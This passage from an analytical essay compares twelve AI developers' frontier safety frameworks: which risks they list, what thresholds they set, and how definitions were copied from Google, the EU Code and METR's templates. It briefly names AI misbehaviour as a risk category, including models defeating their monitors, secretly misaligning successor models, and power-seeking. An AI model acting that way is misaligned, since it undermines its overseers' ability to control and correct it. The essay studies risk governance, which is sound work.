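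Meta's return to open weights is a better test. It began in August with the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). In early September, Meta would not say whether it would release Muse Spark 1.3 openly (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On 15 October, it released an open version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, which people can run at home on two linked desktop computers.

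There is no sign that Meta shortened its list of risk domains again for its 2026 open-weight model, although it would have had reason to if open weights had kept the list short in 2025. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model received extra safety training and met the thresholds for release in a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", but it does not list the domains. The framework's name is new, so Meta may have revised its April document or merely renamed it.

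The result counts only slightly against the hypothesis. A company may find it much harder to remove a risk than to leave it out from the start, particularly since California requires a published justification for material changes. Meta also still keeps its best models closed, and had released Muse Wonder through its own services three days earlier.

Meta had a commercial reason to return to releasing open models. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimates that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one.

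### What the leaders believe

xAI's business is a poor explanation for its first list of risks. In February 2025, xAI made loss of control one of its two categories, while Meta and Amazon left it out. Nothing about selling Grok or owning X would lead a company to do that. Elon Musk's beliefs are a much better explanation, since he had warned about the dangers of AI for years.

They are less useful for explaining what xAI did next. It dropped its tests for power-seeking within six months, and a recent model card has no section on loss of control. In November 2026, Musk was still promoting SpaceX's plans for superintelligence, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). A leader's fears may be enough to get a risk listed, but testing for it takes sustained work by many other people.

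Zuckerberg's beliefs fit Meta's list quite well. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he names misuse in cybersecurity, biological risk and human control of superintelligence among his main concerns. These correspond closely to the three domains in the April framework. He also mentions jobs, surveillance and American leadership, but doesn't list manipulation as a concern.

Zuckerberg's main worry is concentrated power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to repair every system. He concludes that restricting what individuals can do with AI "leads us down the path of centralization". The argument is fairly persuasive for software, where defenders can fix a flaw once they find it, but much less so for biology, because we can't patch the human body as we patch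 software. For biology, he instead argues that people have long been able to make harmful compounds but have rarely caused serious trouble with them.

These beliefs also suit Meta's business, so they are hard to treat as a separate explanation. A chief executive who thinks everyone should have powerful AI will favour open models and a short list of risks, and so will one who simply wants more users. Platformer contrasts Zuckerberg's optimism with the warnings of OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Both companies listed model autonomy as a risk in 2023, which is some evidence that leaders' beliefs matter at companies other than Musk's.

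A change of leadership may have mattered at Meta too. Alexandr Wang joined as chief AI officer in mid-2025, between the two versions of the framework, and the second version makes the chief AI officer responsible for evaluating and mitigating risks. Giella reports that in November 2026 Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint. He also rejected any "handover" of society to AI. He wrote this seven months after Meta listed loss of control, so it doesn't show what he thought when the company made that decision.

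### Distance from the frontier, and expertise

A company with weak models has less reason to worry about risks that only very capable models pose. In July 2025 Patel and colleagues judged that Meta was falling behind its rivals and had lost its lead in open models to the Chinese company DeepSeek. By September 2026, Constantin reports, Wang was saying that Meta's latest model had moved closer to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. As this explanation predicts, Meta's list of risks grew as the company tried to catch up.

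Distance from the frontier does not explain which risks the smaller developers listed. Magic and Naver were much further behind than Meta, yet in 2024 Magic listed autonomous replication and Naver put loss of control first. Magic's deferred tests suggest that distance from the frontier is a better explanation of when companies test than of which risks they list.

Expertise is the most natural explanation for Meta's entry on scams. Meta says it sets thresholds for fraud with help from internal and external experts who study how scams currently work and what limits the people running them. With billions of users, it has plenty of experience to draw on. But Meta has also spent years removing networks of fake accounts that spread propaganda, so expertise should have led it to list manipulation too. Companies can also hire expertise they lack, as Amazon did when it brought in an outside firm to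 test for biological risks.

### How little twelve companies can show

Only two of the twelve companies listed manipulation in December 2025. Even if both had been among the nine without a major social network, as the hypothesis predicts, that would have been weak evidence. Two companies picked at random from the twelve would both be among those nine 55% of the time (36 of the 66 possible pairs).

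Each of the other predictions rests on only one or two companies, and several explanations apply to the same company. In 2025 Meta released open weights, owned the largest social networks, had an optimistic chief executive, lagged behind its rivals and refused to sign the EU Code. Any of these could have shortened its list of risks.

The sample also leaves out the companies that never published a framework. Mistral would have been a useful comparison, since it releases open weights but has no social network. If commercial interests led some companies not to publish, the twelve frameworks would understate the influence of those interests.

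Internal drafts would be much better evidence than more comparisons of this kind. The records of Meta's expert workshops might show whether anyone proposed manipulation as a risk to assess and, if so, why the company rejected it. The business explanation is convincing for Cohere, which states it openly, but without such records it is mostly guesswork for Meta.

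## Did later frameworks copy the leading developers?

Most of the companies' first lists of risks came out before the EU Code and SB 53 were final, and business models explain few of them. Companies may instead have copied their lists from the developers that published first. The table shows how each of the twelve companies treats six risks. "Threshold" means the company describes a level of ability at which it requires more tests or safeguards. "Named" means it mentions the risk as one to assess or study but sets no such level.

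| Framework and version | Biological weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Named | Threshold | Named | – |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Threshold | Named | Threshold | Threshold | Named | – |
| Google, April 2026 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
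| Magic, July 2024 | Threshold | – | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | – |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | – | – |
| G42, February 2025 | Threshold | – | Threshold | – | – | Named |
| Cohere, February 2025 | – | – | Named | – | – | – |
| NVIDIA, August 2025 | Named | Named | Named | – | – | Named |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Named | Named |
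| Meta, April 2026 | Threshold | Named | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | – |
| xAI, June 2026 | Named | Named | Named | – | Named | Named |
| Naver, July 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

For Anthropic and OpenAI, the table uses the versions in METR's December 2025 comparison, to show what later companies could have copied. The table omits some differences. Magic's threshold for loss of control concerns only self-replication. Anthropic covers misaligned models under AI research, while Meta covers AI research under loss of control. OpenAI has tiers for manipulation in a separate framework. Naver's row would have been fuller in 2024, when the company named biochemical weapons and loss of control.

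No company copied another's entire list, since no two rows are identical. The most widely covered risks are cyberattacks, which eleven companies include, and biological weapons, which ten include. Manipulation is the least covered, and only Google has a threshold for it.

### Four kinds of evidence

Similar lists can have innocent causes. From weakest to strongest, the evidence for copying is:

- *The same domains.* This is nearly worthless for weapons and cyberattacks, which governments had listed by 2023. It is somewhat better for rarer items such as manipulation.
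- *The same structure.* Two companies that both set thresholds may just be keeping the promise they made in Seoul. An unusual scheme that turns up twice is more telling.
- *Acknowledged help.* A citation or a note of thanks proves contact, but usually not which ideas a company took.
- *The same wording.* Two people rarely write the same long sentence by chance, so either one copied the other or both copied a third text.

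The best structural evidence of copying is Microsoft's scale of four risk levels, from low to critical. OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a major investor, had introduced the same levels and deployment rule in December 2023. Both companies also rate the risk as critical if a model helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". OpenAI has since dropped the two lower levels, while Microsoft still uses all four.

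The leading developers borrow too. The first footnote of Google's September 2025 framework cites Anthropic, OpenAI, METR, the Frontier Model Forum and the British government. By April 2026 Google had added Anthropic's page on its compliance with SB 53.

An independent argument must give a reason for the chosen risk that would not apply equally well to a different one. Saying that experts advised on the list or that its risks are severe is not enough. Meta's argument about nuclear weapons qualifies because it relies on the shortage of uranium, which would not hinder a cyberattack. The reason does not have to be original, or even good. Departing from the usual list without giving a reason is some evidence of independent thought, though the company may only have wanted less work.

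### Where xAI's definitions come from

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) contains definitions of four risks, and three of them match earlier documents word for word. Microsoft's two new definitions are looser paraphrases.

| Definition | Closest earlier text | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, CBRN weapons | Google, September 2025 | The same 18 words, with the abbreviation in a different place |
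| xAI, manipulation | Google, September 2025 | The same 20 words |
| xAI, cyberattacks | Google, September 2025 | Shares the phrase "development, preparation, and/or execution" |
| xAI, loss of control | EU Code, July 2025 | The same 15 words |
| Microsoft, loss of control | EU Code, July 2025 | The same three verbs in the same order, plus a clause of Microsoft's own |
| Microsoft, manipulation | EU Code, July 2025 | Nearly the same phrase, with "at scale" in place of the Code's targets |

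Manipulation is the clearest case. Both xAI and Google describe models with "high manipulative capabilities" that someone could misuse to cause "large scale harm", and both omit the usual hyphen in "large scale". xAI's footnote to this sentence credits the EU Code for the terminology and does not mention Google. The Code uses the label "harmful manipulation" but does not contain the sentence. Its definition, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, concerns the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs.

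xAI probably worked from Google's version of 17 April 2026, about ten weeks before its own framework took effect. That version has the same definitions, and the text around them is closer to xAI's. In September Google said it was looking for other domains where "severe risks" might arise. In April Google changed this to "significant or severe risks", which is also what xAI wrote. The two companies even share the slightly ungrammatical phrase "current understanding and approach of how". xAI could have found the CBRN sentence without opening Google's document, since METR quotes it, but that would still be copying.

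Google treats loss of control as misalignment, so it has no definition of loss of control for others to copy. xAI instead used the Code's sentence for this risk.

xAI's framework would be better if it had copied more, because the parts it left out or changed matter more than the parts it kept. Like the Code, xAI says it will proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they are not, the Code's first remedy is to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, while xAI says it may offer different features to different users. xAI copied the Code's examples of test methods almost in full, but not the open-ended testing that the Code requires alongside them. It also took Google's definition of manipulation without the threshold that Google attaches to it.

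Microsoft changed more of what it borrowed. The Code covers manipulation of large populations and also of a few "high-stakes decision-makers". A model that persuaded three central bankers to make a ruinous decision would clearly meet the Code's definition, but it might not count as manipulation "at scale" for Microsoft. Microsoft also adds to the Code's definition of loss of control, saying that a model could undermine people's control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms". The company evidently considered the wording, but it set no threshold for either risk.

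### METR's templates and advice

A company can end up with a familiar list without reading any rival's framework, because METR publishes drafts for companies to fill in.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are still well behind the best. It names three risks, which are help with chemical or biological weapons, advanced cyberattacks and automated AI research, and leaves space for others. The developer chooses a maximum score on each of several benchmarks that are cheap to run. If a model reaches any of these scores, the developer has to start thorough testing. A company that uses the template starts with three risks already chosen and has to think only about any it adds.

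Magic's policy and METR's template share an example, which METR is more likely to have taken from Magic than the reverse, unless there was an earlier draft of the template. METR suggests LiveCodeBench as a test related to AI research and gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 48.8% for reference. Magic based its trigger on the same benchmark and score. Magic's policy was in print by July 2024, while METR's template links to a paper from December 2024.

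G42 is a more plausible case. METR notes that a developer can sometimes rule out a dangerous ability by comparing its model's general performance with that of a model someone else has already tested. G42's rule for relying on another company's clearance is much the same, and G42 credits METR with helping to refine its list of risks. But G42 left out AI research, one of METR's three risks, so it did not copy METR's full list along with the method.

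The other template is for developers at the frontier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from August of that year, draws mainly on the EU Code and repeats much of its wording. METR released it into the public domain, so a company can copy it without giving credit. A developer that uses it always assesses the Code's four risks. The Code leaves companies to define their own tiers, but METR suggests some:

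| Risk | METR's suggested tier |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model gives non-experts expert-level help with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people |
| Loss of control through AI research | The model succeeds half the time at machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed |
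| Loss of control through sabotage | The model could, for example, defeat its monitors or secretly make its successors misaligned |
| Manipulation | None; a note tells the developer to define a measurable tier |

METR also offers a simpler way to judge whether a model has reached the weapons tier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each took precautions with a model they thought might have reached a similar level. METR presumes that any model that scores similarly to these on biology tests has reached the tier.

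Microsoft and xAI could have used these tiers for free. Six months after METR published a tier for sabotage, Microsoft was still researching how much loss-of-control risk to accept. METR warns that its suggested safeguards may not be enough, but a provisional threshold would have been better than none.

METR leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of its tier because it expects radiological weapons to kill relatively few people and considers nuclear materials too hard to obtain for a model to make the difference. Meta made the same argument about materials in April 2026, but not the one about deaths, which would have filled the gap in its reasoning on dirty bombs. The argument about materials is old, so Meta may never have looked at METR's template.

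In November 2025, METR added the requirements of California's SB 53 to its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The revised draft has a key that marks which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. This is useful to a company that wants to do only what the law requires. METR seems to have worried about that, since it also says the draft does not represent its recommendations "absent regulatory requirements".

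METR also advises companies directly, and Anthropic, Amazon and G42 have acknowledged its help. METR's comparison of frameworks, which covered three companies when it first appeared in August 2024, groups passages by topic, so anyone who has drafted a framework since then has had convenient examples to imitate.

METR and the companies probably influenced each other. Amazon's weapons threshold, from February 2025, describes a model that gives non-experts "expert-level, interactive instruction". METR's August template uses a similar phrase, "expert-level, interactive guidance".

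### The Frontier Model Forum's consensus

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI can also compare their lists through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) describes members' biological thresholds as "slight variations" on a single threshold. A model reaches that threshold if, compared with other available resources, it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or use biological threats.

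The Forum printed the six companies' thresholds together, so the differences are easy to see. The table covers each framework's thresholds for less skilled attackers as of May 2025.

| Company | Whom the model helps | What the help is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | Online resources of 2023 |
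| Google | A person or group with few resources | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Existing tools, including other models |
| Microsoft | Someone with, for example, a scientific or technical education | Current tools, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 |

The differences are larger than "slight variations" suggests, especially between OpenAI's fixed baseline and baselines that move as tools improve. Amazon and Meta also ask whether the attacker could succeed reliably or consistently, which is harder to show than a single success. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" help has no agreed definition and that its members fully agree only on the need to measure help for low-skilled attackers.

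In June, the Frontier Model Forum reported a consensus on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The evidence for it was modest, since it showed only that each member had included risks from at least two of the three areas.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had all published their first lists by February 2025, before either report came out, so neither report could have influenced those lists. Earlier conversations at the Forum might have, but the reports do not describe what members told one another. Microsoft cites the June report, but manipulation is not one of that report's three domains, so the report does not explain why Microsoft added manipulation in 2026.

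Meta probably influenced the Forum more than the reverse. The Forum's four features of a suitable risk closely resemble the tests Meta had published four months earlier.

### Innocent explanations

Several companies could have chosen to assess biological weapons and cyberattacks without reading one another's frameworks. Both were on government lists of AI risks in 2023. Companies also draw on a fairly small group of specialists, and a biosecurity expert who advises two of them will presumably warn both about pandemics. The Frontier Model Forum argues that countries generally recognise the risks in these frameworks, whereas views of other AI harms may depend more on culture. The companies may also be right to choose these risks, since an engineered pandemic is surely among the worst things a model could help to cause.

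Companies also have a legitimate reason to use the Code's exact words. Microsoft and xAI both signed its safety chapter, and so promised a regulator that they would assess four risks. If they defined those risks differently, the regulator might reasonably ask what the differences mean.

These explanations can account for most of the opening table, as well as xAI's definition of loss of control and both of Microsoft's new definitions. They do not account for the two definitions that xAI shares with Google, which is a competitor rather than a regulator.

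### Comparable lists and shared blind spots

Shared lists of risks make it easier to compare the safety of different companies' models, because researchers can build one test and run it on many models. xAI and Amazon, for instance, both use the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench. Small developers can also reuse methods that larger ones developed. Google argues that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, presumably because an attacker blocked by one company's model can try another's.

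Companies that start from the same template could all miss the same risk, because their lists might contain little more thought than a single list. If twelve companies drew up their lists separately, one of them might notice something that the other eleven had overlooked.

The frameworks may share two blind spots: damage to public mental health and concentration of power. The Code gives both as examples of risks that signatories should consider, and METR's August template also mentions concentration of power among the risks to review. None of the versions in the opening table has either as a risk domain. The unusual risks in Meta's framework, such as drone attacks, and in NVIDIA's, such as large-scale discrimination, come from companies with their own methods.

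Sharing a list of risks can lead companies to overlook the same ones, and it currently does little to make their assessments comparable. Their headings match, but their baselines and assumptions about attackers differ, so an outsider still can't compare Amazon's rating of a model with OpenAI's. It would be better for companies to agree on identical thresholds for the few risks that everyone accepts, and for each to look separately for risks that nobody else has listed.

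### From adopting the list to arguing for another

The table places the nine later companies in order, starting with the one that did most to adopt existing text.

| Company | Place on the scale | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Adopts | Uses the Code's four risks, with definitions from Google and the Code |
| Microsoft | Adopts two risks, adapts three | Paraphrases the Code for its 2026 additions; uses OpenAI's old scale for the original three |
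| Amazon | Adapts | Resembles Google's 2024 framework; gives a reason for AI research only |
| Magic | Adapts | Changes the usual order and sets its own thresholds; does not explain the order |
| G42 | Adapts, with some argument | Gives criteria for a shorter list and names its advisers |
| Naver | Adapted in 2024, argues in 2026 | Used Google's testing intervals at first; now argues for assessing services |
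| Meta | Argues, with gaps | Publishes tests for choosing risks and explains some omissions, but not manipulation |
| NVIDIA | Argues | Derives its hazards from its own principles, then checks them against the literature |
| Cohere | Argues | Explains why it rejects thresholds for catastrophic risks |

xAI and Naver have moved in opposite directions. xAI gave up an arrangement of its own for a longer list with less argument, while Naver replaced conventional risks with a system built around its own services.

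The order of Amazon and Magic means little, because Magic departed further from the usual list but explained less.

Meta's sources are the hardest to identify. Its new standard, whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, resembles the wording of SB 53. But Google's September 2025 framework uses the same two words in a passage about which models pose an acceptable risk. Two words are weak evidence of copying, and either source would explain only how Meta judges a model, not how it chooses risks. Meta already had its method for choosing risks in February 2025, and no earlier framework had one like it.

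A company's place on this scale is a poor guide to how good its framework is. Cohere argues hardest for its own list but covers only one of the six risks in the opening table, while Microsoft borrowed heavily and covers all six. Cohere, NVIDIA and Naver, which made some of the strongest arguments for lists of their own, are also the three companies that METR found to have no capability thresholds. This makes some sense, because a company that thinks the danger lies in how people use a model has less reason to set a limit on the model itself. That reasoning doesn't excuse xAI, because the Code it copied from requires measurable tiers.
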